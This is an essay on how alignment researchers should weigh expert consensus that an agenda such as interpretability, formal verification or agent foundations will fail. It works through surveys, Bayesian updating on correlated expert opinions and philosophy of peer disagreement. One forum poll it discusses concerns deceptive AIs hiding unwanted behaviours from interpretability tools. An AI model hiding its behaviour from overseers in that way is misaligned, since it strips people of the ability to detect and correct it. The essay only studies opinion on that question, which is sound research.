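# How much weight alignment researchers should give expert consensus that an approach won't work

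## What the verdict "it won't work" can mean, and who gives it

AI alignment research tries to build AI systems that do what people want. Its researchers follow several research agendas, each with its own method and its own account of how the work would help make AI safe. Many agendas aim at AI systems more capable than today's, so nobody can yet run the decisive test, and researchers who must choose between agendas rely on expert opinion. Someone who takes up an agenda will often hear that most experts expect it to fail. An expert judgment that an approach won't work is a negative verdict, and the question is how much such a verdict should change what an alignment researcher believes and works on.

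One recent verdict concerns mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding out what its internal parts compute. On 30 July 2026 Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people interested in AI risk write, to vote on a set of statements. One of them read: "Deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours from mechanistic interpretability tools". Of those who voted, 84% agreed, according to CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking*. (CaML, short for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, is the research group that ran the polls.)

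An interpretability researcher who sees that figure might wonder whether to change fields. That depends on what the voters meant, because "it won't work" can stand for at least four different claims:

- The approach is impossible in principle. No amount of time or money would make it succeed.
- It is possible, but not in time. It would arrive after the AI systems that needed it.
- It is achievable, but no help with safety. The research would succeed on its own terms and leave the danger where it was.
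- It would help, but it is a poor use of the next researcher or the next grant.

These claims need different evidence. A claim of impossibility needs an argument about limits, ideally a proof; repeated failures support it only weakly. "Not in time" requires forecasting both when the method will be ready and when the AI will arrive. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, reports when 59 attendees of a meeting on existential risk thought there would be an even chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The organisers defined AGI as AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045. A method that needs fifteen more years would be too late by the median estimate but in time by the latest one, so two respondents could agree about the method and still disagree about whether it will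 come too late.

The verdict "no help with safety" is a claim about an agenda's theory of impact, the steps by which its supporters expect it to reduce risk. The theory fails if any one of those steps fails. A verdict on the next grant depends on how the agenda compares with other uses of the money, so it can change when a big funder enters or leaves the field, even if nobody has learned anything new about the agenda.

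Experts distinguish between these claims when asked about them separately. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to rate technical areas of AI safety and security on two statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The first, on importance, was that resolving an area's core challenges would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 million in damage multiplied a thousandfold, or $10 billion. The second, on tractability, was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Access control and interface hardening, a branch of security work, scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Research on the limits of transformers, the network design behind today's chatbots, scored 2.33 for importance and 3.67 for tractability. Only three or four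 people rated each area, so the scores are weak evidence, but they illustrate why a judgment about whether funding would bring progress in an area shouldn't be treated as a judgment about whether that progress would make anyone safer.

*Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on how the field might settle its disputes, draws a similar line. It calls for agreement on whether a given agenda would contribute to alignment if it succeeded, but leaves people free to disagree about which agenda is most promising or most likely to succeed. The essay draws the line there because rival agendas often make different predictions about AI systems that nobody can experiment on yet, and researchers also disagree about how much they can learn about later models from today's. They can at least argue about the "if it succeeded" question without waiting for those systems.

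The interpretability statement is closest to "no help with safety", but it covers only one use of the tools. CaML defined deceptive AIs in a footnote as AIs that are trying to hide features of themselves from humans and operators. So a voter who agreed was saying that an AI that tries to hide something from these tools will be able to. The statement has no date and doesn't specify how much influence the AI has over its own training, although one researcher on CaML's panel thought the answer depended entirely on that influence. A person could vote "agree" and still expect interpretability to catch plenty of bad behaviour in models that aren't hiding it, and fund more interpretability research.

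### Three agendas

Neural networks are trained rather than programmed by hand. Training sets billions of numbers inside the network, and the result works without anyone knowing how. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which internal parts represent which concepts and carry out which steps, hoping to notice a dangerous goal or a lie that the model's behaviour does not reveal. Some of them want to reverse-engineer the network completely. Others practise pragmatic interpretability, which uses lighter tools on specific safety problems. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) explicitly contrasts this approach with complete reverse-engineering.

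Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification. Engineers already do this for some computer hardware and software. The best-known proposal for extending it to advanced AI, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings; a specification of which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the AI satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* describes one version in which such a system would stand between human users and a potentially dangerous AI and let through only provably safe actions.

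Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what goals, agency and reasoning are. Its researchers want results that hold for powerful AI of any design. A typical topic is embedded agency, which concerns how an agent can reason well about a world that contains it. The standard mathematics of decision-making places the agent outside the world it acts on.

These are small fields. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives rough headcounts, in full-time equivalents. It lists 100 to 200 people in reverse-engineering of networks, 50 to 100 in sparse coding (which breaks a network's activity into separate, readable features), and 30 to 60 in pragmatic interpretability. Its range for guaranteed-safe AI, 10 to 100, is so wide that probably nobody has counted. It has no figure for agent foundations, but neighbouring lines of theory, such as natural abstractions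 and tiling agents, have one to ten people each. By comparison, it estimates that more than 500 people work on iterative alignment, the routine work of adjusting models by optimising their output.

The interpretability figures can't be added up to a total, since some names appear under several headings. Arb Research also spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. Still, the orders of magnitude matter for anyone who hears that "most experts" reject agent foundations. Hardly anyone works on agent foundations, so most of those experts must be judging it from outside.

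### Who counts as an expert

Specialists in an agenda know the most about it, including the failed attempts that were never published, but they also chose to work on it. Someone who thought formal verification was hopeless would rarely have spent years on it, so a poll of verification specialists would miss most of the doubters. Specialists' opinions of rival agendas deserve the same caution. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that its own approach is necessary and that the main alternatives are inadequate. The second claim is a negative verdict on much of the field from people with a stake in a competing approach.

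Specialists' negative verdicts are more credible when they concern their own work, because specialists tend to be biased in its favor. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, then a popular tool for sparse coding, and gave them lower priority. Arb Research lists that report among the company's safety output for 2025. The verdict was about one tool and what the team should work on in the following months, and the team continued to do interpretability research.

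Alignment researchers who work on something else understand what an agenda is for and have less at stake in its success, but they compete with it for money and recruits. They also read the same forums and attend the same meetings, so a hundred of them may hold far fewer than a hundred independent opinions. One commenter on the February 2026 leaders' survey complained that the organisers had selected attendees for shared views and given them memos by prominent figures to read. The commenter guessed that the group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. Another commenter defended the survey, saying that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent and that many people had probably filled in the survey before reading much of them. Neither commenter could show how large the effect was.

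Of the three groups, machine-learning researchers at large have the least stake in which alignment agenda wins, and they know from daily work how neural networks behave. But many of them don't know the arguments about alignment, and their profession has given them a different bias. According to a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), the field went through several "winters" after promising too much, and its researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future. People with that training will tend to rate research on AI systems that don't exist yet lower, whatever its merits.

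The groups overlap, which makes claims about what "mainstream experts" think hard to check. The safety chapter of the AAAI report lists as an open question whether anyone can formally verify that an AI system meets safety requirements, "or is this hopeless in the age of neural networks?" A critic could quote that line as evidence that the mainstream doubts verification, even though one of the chapter's two chairs was Stuart Russell, whom Shallow Review names among the people associated with guaranteed-safe AI.

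### What the surveys measured

The 84% agreement about interpretability came from self-selected forum visitors, who cast 1,444 votes over 15 statements, or about 96 per statement. They voted on a scale from −5 to +5, and the 84% counts everyone above the midpoint, however weakly they agreed. CaML had earlier put the same statement privately to a panel of 14 researchers, who were split, with an average of +0.4 and a standard deviation of 2.6.

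The panel can't support the conclusion that people who know more about interpretability worry less about deceptive AIs evading it. Howie Lempel commented that around five of the 14 members seemed to be mainly researchers on animal welfare or digital sentience, and CaML accepted the criticism. Only one member listed Goodfire, an interpretability company, as an affiliation. No one has measured what interpretability specialists as a group think of the statement.

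O'Brien and colleagues came closer to polling the specialists. They invited 515 researchers, mostly lead authors of the papers their survey cited as examples of each area, and 53 answered between December 2024 and March 2025. The table gives the respondents' mean ratings for areas that belong to the three agendas or are close to them, with the number of raters in brackets. A rating of 3 is neutral. Each area's rank is its place among 76 areas ordered by importance multiplied by tractability.

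| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 13 |
| Interpretability foundations | 3.38 (8) | 3.43 (7) | 55 |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 60 |
| Building verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 45 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 54 |
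| Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 53 |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) | 59 |

None of these averages falls below neutral, so they don't show a consensus that formal verification or agent foundations will fail. Respondents were, on average, roughly neutral about tractability, and they were asked only whether $10 million over two years would produce measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this wording may put long-term research at a disadvantage. Someone who expects embedded agency to take ten years and then prove decisive should disagree with the tractability statement.

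Some of the averages also hide strong disagreement. On a five-point scale, the variance reaches about 4 when half the raters choose 1 and half choose 5. For "building verifiable and robust AI architectures" it was 2.63 on importance and 2.97 on tractability, the widest disagreement in the survey. Feature and circuit analysis, the part of interpretability that studies the components of networks, came next, with a variance of 2.95 on importance. But the raters who judged applied interpretability nearly all agreed that it was worth doing, with a variance of 0.55 on importance. A newcomer told that "experts doubt interpretability" should ask whether they doubt feature and circuit analysis or applied interpretability.

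Selection probably raised all these ratings, since O'Brien and colleagues encouraged people to rate only areas they knew, but it may have raised the theoretical ones less. Respondents picked broad categories and then saw every area within them. The four verification and theory areas drew ten to twelve raters each, so much the same people probably rated all four. If so, most of those judging embedded agency worked in neighbouring areas and had less reason to rate it generously. With eleven raters, though, two more enthusiasts or two more sceptics would move an average by a few tenths of a point.

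In the February 2026 survey of leaders, respondents could choose up to three of 14 sub-fields that they thought most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% of the 58 respondents chose technical AI safety research, which put it tenth, behind advocacy, policy and relations between China and the United States. This low ranking doesn't show that respondents expected technical agendas to fail, because someone who considers technical research vital but already well supplied would also leave it off the list.

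A comment under the CaML polls makes the opposite judgment about agent foundations. The writer calls it neglected relative to everything else, grants that others may think it too intractable to become useful, and adds that "it looks like barely anyone is trying." Doubt about feasibility is consistent with the comment's favourable view of adding another researcher. Whether it is sensible to work on something one expects to fail is a separate question.

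Beyond these numbers, claims about what "the field thinks" usually rest on no survey. For formal verification, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply from a supporter of the agenda, names the two most substantive critiques its author had found in writing or on record: a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. The other objections it answers came from sources such as personal conversations and social media. The two critics may well be right, and their arguments deserve a hearing, but these objections don't show what most researchers think. CaML's July polls had no statement about formal verification or agent foundations, so the closest thing to a count is the ten or so ratings per area from O'Brien and colleagues.

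Even the word "consensus" in a title can mislead. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an expert meeting in May 2026. Such a document records what participants were willing to put their names to, but not how many of them privately expect a given agenda to fail.

### Three quarters against scaling

The best-known survey result on whether an AI approach will work is about capabilities. In a survey AAAI ran of its community for its 2025 report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants. Two thirds gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students.

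The 76% may be a share of many fewer than 475 people, because participants chose which themes to answer. A little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other AI with a physical body. The chapter on that second theme includes a warning to keep this self-selection in mind. The warning applies equally to AGI, because people with strong views on it are likely to volunteer them.

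The question's wording is a bigger problem than the sample. "Current AI approaches" is broader than chatbots, but The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, narrowed it to language models. "Scaling up" might mean only bigger models and more data, or it might include the better training methods that companies add every few months. The question also gave no date, so one respondent could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2035 through one new idea, while another could give the same answer because they expected progress to stop the following year.

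AI models kept improving. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test spanning many academic disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Later models have scored far higher. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. The Singapore AI Safety Institute wrote in 2026 that frontier AI systems' capabilities had advanced rapidly. Even so, the leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for an even chance of AGI.

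Anyone who took the 76% to mean that AI was about to stall was badly wrong. It is harder to say whether the respondents were wrong, because AAAI counted those who meant that size alone would not be enough together with those who meant that the whole approach was near its ceiling. Companies have improved their models through better algorithms and training methods as well as more computing power, and only the first group could cite the better algorithms in its defense.

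## How far a negative verdict should move a belief

Suppose a researcher gives an agenda a 20% chance of working, under a fixed definition of "working", and then learns that experts reject it. How far that estimate should fall depends on how often those experts reject approaches that fail and how often they reject approaches that work.

If 100 approaches each have a 20% chance of working, about 20 will work and 80 will fail. Experts who reject 90% of the failures and 50% of the successes will turn down 72 approaches that would fail and 10 that would work, so a rejection lowers an approach's chance of working from 20% to about 12% (10 in 82). Better judges might reject 95% of the failures and only 10% of the successes. They would turn down 76 approaches that would fail and 2 that would work, so their rejection would lower the chance to about 3% (2 in 78).

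Bayes' rule gives the same answers using odds, which make it easier to add further evidence. The odds are the probability that the approach works divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio of the verdict is the probability of a rejection if the approach works, divided by the probability of a rejection if it fails. The rule is:

odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio

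For the first group of experts, the ratio is 0.50/0.90, or about 0.56. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.56 gives odds of 0.139, or a probability of about 12%. The table applies the rule to a few other groups, always starting from 20%.

| Failures rejected | Successes rejected | Likelihood ratio | Chance after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0.56 | 12% |
| 100% | 50% | 0.50 | 11% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 3% |
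| 95% | 10% | 0.11 | 3% |
| 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

Almost all of the difference between 12% and 3% comes from how often experts reject ideas that later work. Experts who caught every failure but also rejected half the successes would only lower the researcher's estimate to 11%. A critic who rejected everything would be right 80% of the time in this example, but their verdicts would be worthless as evidence. Because most new ideas fail, the researcher needs to know what an agenda's critics said about the ideas that succeeded, not just that they have usually been right. The rates in the table are invented, and real ones have to come from experts' track records.

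A rejection also has to be an actual judgment to count as evidence against an approach. Scott Alexander, in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, recalls that when he became interested in AI risk around 2007, people told him no legitimate AI expert was seriously worried. He found that this was mostly true, but the experts hadn't examined the risk and dismissed it. It was outside their area. He contrasts this with the claim that vaccines cause autism, which experts in the field have considered and rejected. People who have never looked at an approach will fail to endorse it whether or not it works, so their silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Being ignored isn't evidence for an idea either, and Alexander admits that astronomers also ignore obvious cranks.

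### Twenty experts are rarely twenty opinions

Now suppose twenty experts all reject the agenda, and each rejection is weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.7. One rejection alone would lower the researcher's credence from 20% to about 15%. If the twenty opinions are independent, the researcher multiplies the odds by 0.7 twenty times and ends at about 0.02%, or one chance in 5,000. Twenty opinions this weak justify that much confidence only if they are independent.

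Expert opinions are independent if, once we know whether the approach works, one expert's opinion doesn't help us predict another's. Experts who trained together or rely on the same few papers aren't independent in this sense, because an error in those papers will mislead all of them.

Statistics has a standard correction for measurements with shared errors. Take n measurements whose errors have the same variance (the average squared error), and let ρ be the correlation between any two of the errors. Averaging independent measurements divides the variance by n. Averaging correlated ones divides it only by

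effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so n correlated measurements are worth that many independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, twenty experts have an effective number of 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Multiplying by 0.7 only 1.9 times takes the researcher from 20% to about 11%.

Adding more experts of the same kind barely changes the result. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, which is 2 here, so a thousand experts would still leave the researcher's belief at about 11%. One more expert, independent of the first twenty, would lower it to 8%. If ρ were only 0.1, the original twenty would count as about seven independent opinions and the belief would fall to 2%. Nobody has measured ρ for alignment researchers, and plausible guesses give very different answers.

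Using the formula this way is an approximation, because it applies exactly to averages of measurements, such as thermometer readings, while a rejection is a yes-or-no vote. An exact answer requires the probability of the whole pattern of votes if the approach works and if it fails, and ρ alone doesn't determine those probabilities. Suppose each expert rejects 90% of failures and 63% of successes, which gives the ratio of 0.7. Suppose also that all twenty copy a single opinion half the time and judge independently the other half. The correlation is again 0.5, but a unanimous rejection now leaves the researcher with about a 13% probability that the approach works.

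Unanimity also matters, since "most experts" usually means that some disagree. At the same rejection rates, experts decline to reject 37% of approaches that succeed and 10% of those that fail, so each dissent has a likelihood ratio of 3.7 in the agenda's favour. If sixteen of twenty independent experts reject an agenda and four don't, the four dissents offset nearly all the effect of the sixteen rejections, and the researcher ends up giving the agenda about a 13% chance of success. These experts reject approaches so readily that we should expect only about two dissenters in twenty for an approach that will fail and about seven for one that will succeed, and four falls between the two. An 80% majority against an agenda can therefore be weak evidence even when the opinions are fully independent.

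Experts' opinions can also become correlated when they defer to each other. In *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis (2017) imagines that Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely and Beatrice thinks it is 40% likely. Beatrice respects Adam, so she moves to 60%. Charlie, who privately thinks 40%, then averages his own opinion with the two he hears. He gets 60%, when the average of the three private opinions is 53%, because he has counted part of Adam's opinion twice. Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, one for how likely the claim seems on one's own judgment and another for what one believes after taking others into account, and mostly publishing the first. A poll of alignment researchers would be more useful if it asked for that number too.

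### Disagreeing with an equal

It's harder to choose a likelihood ratio when the experts have read the same arguments as the researcher. The researcher then learns only that capable people weighed the known facts differently. Philosophers have studied a simplified version of this problem, in which two epistemic peers disagree. By Adam Elga's definition, you regard someone as your peer if you think the two of you would be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed.

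Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, holds that you should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as your own, which he calls the equal weight view. It is the strongest of the conciliatory views, which all recommend moving at least a little toward the other person. Thomas Kelly (2010) discusses a case that shows the appeal. Two equally sharp-eyed people watch a close horse race and disagree about which horse won. Neither has any reason to trust their own eyes more, so both should suspend judgment until they learn more. Kelly notes that David Christensen is also sympathetic to "splitting the difference" in such cases. Elga argues that refusing to do so is absurd because you could then come to regard yourself as the better judge simply by counting up your disagreements and scoring each one as the other person's mistake.

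One worry about the equal weight view is that it seems to require suspending judgment on almost every interesting question, since smart, well-informed friends disagree about almost all of them. Elga (2006), in a draft of the same paper, denies that it does, because he counts someone as your peer only if you regard them as equally likely to be right. Two alignment researchers who disagree about formal verification will often also disagree about when powerful AI will arrive and whether anyone can model the world mathematically. Each thinks the other is wrong about the whole cluster, so neither regards the other as a peer. This answers the worry, but it also lets anyone disqualify a critic by pointing to the critic's other opinions.

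A deeper problem is that the equal weight view seems to undermine itself. As Brian Weatherson observes, it is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so by its own standard its supporters should move toward the opposing view. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this refutes views that recommend giving ground on everything. He answers that a view can recommend giving ground on many subjects but not on disagreement itself. The exemption looks convenient, but a researcher deciding about interpretability can accept it, because that decision isn't about the theory of disagreement.

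Kelly rejects the equal weight view. *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* defends the total evidence view, on which a justified belief depends on everything one knows, including the original arguments and the fact that a peer disagrees. If one peer read the arguments correctly and the other misread them, they don't have to adopt a belief halfway between their two conclusions. The arguments still support the first peer's conclusion, though that peer should become somewhat less sure of it.

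Lewis has a good objection to any such mixture. Your opinion already summarizes the arguments as you see them, so if you average it with your peer's opinion and then shift the result toward your own reading of the arguments, you count your reading twice. And someone who misread the arguments will feel just as entitled to the shift as someone who didn't. A defender of Kelly can reply that this objection assumes the two summaries are equally good, and the original arguments might be evidence that they aren't. For example, someone who has checked a proof line by line has evidence about whether it is correct, beyond the fact that two people disagree about it.

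The likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule has to take account of everything the researcher already knows. Suppose experts reject an agenda because of one published argument, and the researcher thinks one of its steps is false. If the researcher is right, the argument would have persuaded the experts whether or not the agenda works, so their verdict has a likelihood ratio near 1. If the researcher is wrong, the verdict is as strong as evidence as it was before. How much weight to give it therefore depends on how likely it is that the researcher has found an error.

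People who think they have found an argument the experts missed are usually wrong, according to Lewis. Often the experts already know the argument and consider it weak, or have answered it in papers the newcomer hasn't read. He suggests publishing the argument and watching whether experts change their minds. He also describes a bet in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves substantially toward that case, and the contrarian pays otherwise. An interpretability or verification researcher could run this test for a few days of an expert's pay.

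### How modest to be

Lewis thinks that in virtually all cases a person's beliefs should follow the balance of opinion among their peers and superiors, with their own conviction given no more weight than any other peer's. He imagines an outsider, Oliver, who knows nothing about trees but knows that Adam and Beatrice are equally reliable at identifying them. Adam is 80% sure a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. Oliver should say 60%, because over ten thousand trees he would make smaller errors by averaging than by always siding with one of them. Adam also knows that he and Beatrice are equally reliable. His position differs from Oliver's only in that one of the two opinions is his own, which doesn't make it more accurate.

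Most experts are better judges of their subject than a newcomer is. Lewis compares the newcomer to a sundial, which adds practically nothing once you have read an atomic clock. He applies this reasoning to some claims that scientists overwhelmingly reject and puts the chance that cold fusion has ever occurred at about one in 100,000.

Simple averaging isn't quite right, as Lewis himself shows with a counterexample. Someone flips two coins out of sight. You learn that the first is heads and your friend learns that the second is heads, so each of you reports a 50% chance that both are. The average is 50%, but together you can work out that the chance is 100%, because either of you would have said zero on seeing tails. When experts hold different evidence, they should move each other's estimates past the average. If two independent experts each start at 20% and end at 12%, using the 0.56 ratio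 from earlier, their combined evidence justifies about 7%.

The main practical difficulty is deciding whom to defer to. If someone had asked in the early 1940s whether there would soon be explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, explosives experts would generally have said no, and the physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. To know which group to follow, you need to know that the question is really about physics, and by then you are forming your own view of the subject. Lewis concedes that weighing groups and correcting for selection can come close to doing this, but replies that some clues are still easier to get than an understanding of the physics. You could ask which group changed its mind after the two talked, or what a third party with access to both decided. In this case, the American and German governments acted as if the physicists might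 be right.

He also suggests a compromise that suits alignment agendas well. You use your own judgment to identify the claims a conclusion depends on, then defer to experts on each claim. Someone assessing guaranteed-safe AI could list the steps in its theory of impact, then ask verification engineers whether proofs of the necessary size are feasible, and ask people who build scientific models whether an adequate world model is feasible. Neither group is expert in the whole agenda, so this avoids asking them to judge it.

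Deferring to experts doesn't always mean siding with an approach's critics. Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe what the relevant experts converge on, and to have little confidence in any answer if they don't converge. Respondents to O'Brien and colleagues' survey were close to neutral on the tractability of formal verification and embedded agency. A newcomer who took those ratings as the experts' opinion and deferred to it would be unsure whether either agenda will succeed.

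### When a field's incentives make it unreliable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks this kind of modesty goes wrong by treating all expert groups alike. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), he argues that one should look at a field's incentives before deciding how far to trust it. Traders who spot a mispriced stock can make money by trading it, which corrects the price, so an amateur should assume the price is about right. But in many institutions, people can notice a mistake and gain nothing by fixing it.

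Alexander's *Book Review* (2017) illustrates the point with central bankers who must choose between a respectable policy and an unusual one. With his made-up scores, a banker earns 10 points under either policy if the economy booms. If it collapses, the banker loses nothing under the respectable policy and 10 points under the unusual one. If the respectable policy has a 40% chance of producing a boom, a banker who cares only about points will stick with it unless the unusual policy's chance is above 70%. So everyone at the bank could know that the unusual policy was better, and the bank would still not adopt it.

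Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to research. In his simplified model, academics take any project likely to yield enough citations per day of work, and funders pay for any project that brings enough prestige per dollar. A project that would do enormous good but offers little of either doesn't get done. It needs both a funder and a qualified researcher, so one altruist in either role can't rescue it alone.

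These incentives raise the share of good approaches that experts reject. Reviewers who look foolish when they back an odd agenda that fails, but lose nothing when they turn down one that would have worked, will turn down many of both, so their verdicts have a likelihood ratio closer to 1. This is a reason to discount the verdict, but a researcher who discounted it completely would only be back at 20%, with no new reason to believe the agenda will work.

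Yudkowsky doesn't recommend habitually trusting one's own theories over a field's. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, he says it is much easier to pick the right side in a dispute between experts than to outdo the experts, just as it's easier to guess which of four runners will win a 50-kilometre race than to win it. He thinks a person might substantially improve on existing knowledge up to twice in a lifetime, after years of effort, but can side with one group of experts against another quite often. By that standard, a newcomer who joins an agenda with several capable supporters makes a much smaller claim than someone who starts a new one.

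Alexander objects that the book never deals with how often deference works. Deference mostly helps by preventing losses, so people who defer have no great deeds to point to. His father kept leaving sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, but didn't because he accepted that nearly everyone who felt that way was wrong. Lewis adds that showing experts are biased isn't enough, because you also have to show that you're better. Most cranks have a story about why the establishment won't listen, and biased experts may still know much more than you do.

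The book's main success story is also doubtful. Yudkowsky had sided with economists who said that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and he wrote that real growth went from negative to 2.3% when the bank changed course in 2013. Matthew Barnett's *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023) points out that, according to official data, real output hadn't been falling before 2013 except during the global recession. Barnett sees no clear change in the trend afterwards. He doesn't argue that the new policy was a mistake, and it may have worked, since Japanese stocks rose as if investors expected it to help and unemployment fell well below its 2006 boom level. But the case is now weak evidence that an outsider can confidently spot such errors.

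Yudkowsky's best answer to his critics is that claims about incentives can be tested. He describes a cynical theory that American hospitals kept giving some babies a harmful nutritional fluid because parents may not really care about newborns. If that were true, few parents would go to great lengths to get the safer product, but some drove for hours every month to buy it in another state. He warns that people who go looking for broken institutions will find them everywhere, and he advises betting real money to find out when this has happened.

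He reports losing one such bet. After experiments had ruled out 90% of the possible masses for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted, he bet $25 at even odds that nobody would ever find it. If odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the particle had been justified at the start, with all the possible masses equally likely, ruling out nine tenths of them would have cut the odds to 0.9 to 1, or about even. So he was betting that theoretical physics was too unreliable to justify the original 9 to 1. Physicists found the particle in the remaining tenth, and he raised his opinion of their other predictions. A critic of mainstream opinion about alignment could keep a similar record, at least for predictions that come due within a year or two.

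### Could a verdict ever settle the matter?

So far this section has treated a verdict only as a reason to adjust a probability, but the philosopher Peter Vickers thinks some agreement among scientists is strong enough to treat a claim as secure. In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), he proposes that a claim will last as long as science does if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it would call the claim a scientific fact. People can apply this test without judging the evidence themselves, which is too vast for any one person to master. Vickers says no claim that met the test has ever been overturned.

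The diversity requirement is the vaguest part. It should depend on whether people bring different perspectives, which counting nationalities or genders measures only roughly. Vickers sets aside nineteenth-century classical physics, which looks like a counterexample, because about 99% of its physicists were men. That may be a fair description, but it doesn't show that they lacked different perspectives on physics. A condition this flexible can exclude almost any awkward case. "Fact" is also ambiguous, since two biologists can be equally convinced of evolution and disagree about whether to call it "true" in public. An outsider who looks for the consensus in leading journals has to assume that journals select for quality, but they also reward researchers for splitting their findings into many small papers.

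In *Second-Level Evidence for Future-Proof Science*, Mario Alai asks why Vickers's test of 95% scientific agreement should keep working. Scientists might reach that level of agreement partly through conformity, and Vickers relies on the historical record instead of a full explanation. Alai suggests that successful risky predictions could provide one. Astronomers used Newton's theory to predict Neptune's position and were off by only about one degree out of 360. He puts the chance of doing that well with false assumptions at 1 in 180. Even so, he concludes that a 95% consensus shows only that a claim is at least partly true, since a false claim such as "All swans are white" can still produce correct predictions throughout Europe.

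Alai moves too quickly from "a false theory would rarely get this right" to "this theory is probably true", because he leaves out how likely the theory was to begin with. Bayes' rule accounts for this prior probability. Suppose an agenda makes a prediction that is certain to succeed if the agenda is sound and has a 1 in 180 chance otherwise. Success would multiply the odds that the agenda is sound by 180. If strong critics had lowered that probability to 3%, success would raise it to about 85%. One good test can outweigh a great deal of expert opinion, so an agenda's supporters have reason to look for predictions they can check early.

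The recent surveys don't come close to meeting Vickers's standard for the claim that an alignment agenda won't work. Agreement in the forum poll on interpretability was only 84%, even with the lukewarm voters included. The communities are also too small. O'Brien and colleagues had eleven raters for formal verification, and since ten out of eleven is 91%, the vote would have had to be unanimous to pass. An agenda with active researchers will seldom get that, because some of them presumably expect it to succeed.

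The main obstacle to treating "this won't work" as a fact is that it is usually a forecast, and better surveys wouldn't change that. The outcome depends on ideas nobody has had yet and on how fast AI develops, and few scientists would call such a forecast a fact, however strongly they believed it. Proofs of impossibility are an exception, because mathematicians will call a theorem a fact. But a theorem applies only where its assumptions hold, and someone still has to judge whether the agenda needs what the theorem rules out.

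A negative verdict that falls short of Vickers's threshold of 95% agreement may still be right, because he offers the threshold only as a sufficient condition for trusting a claim. Most correct doubts about new research probably fall short of it, so an agenda's supporters can't take much comfort when a verdict against them does too. Experts might come near 95% agreement on narrower claims about the present, such as that nobody can yet fully reverse-engineer a leading AI model. A researcher who accepts that claim as settled still has to estimate whether it will be true in ten years.

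## When an unlikely approach is still worth working on

A researcher who has lowered their estimate of an agenda's chance of working from 20% to 3% should expect it to fail, but it may still be worth working on. A more promising agenda may already have so many people that one more would hardly matter, while this one may have too few to test it properly.

### Believing an idea and working on it

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. His standard for acceptance is whether scientists may "treat it as if it were true" (quoted in Duerr and Fischer, 2025, *Rationally warranted promise*). Pursuing a theory means developing it, applying it to new problems and testing it, which scientists can do without believing it. For much of the nineteenth century, many chemists used John Dalton's atomic theory in their research while declining to accept it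 (Whitt, 1990, *Theory Pursuit*). New theories nearly always start with less evidence than the theories they compete with, so they depend on people who will work on them without accepting them.

Laudan also proposed that pursuing a research tradition is rational if its ability to solve problems is improving faster than that of any rival (von Eckardt, 1990, *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*). This rule explains why scientists leave a successful but stalled theory for a young one. It is less useful for comparing alignment agendas, because an agenda with ten people will usually solve problems more slowly than one with three hundred, even if the smaller agenda's idea is better.

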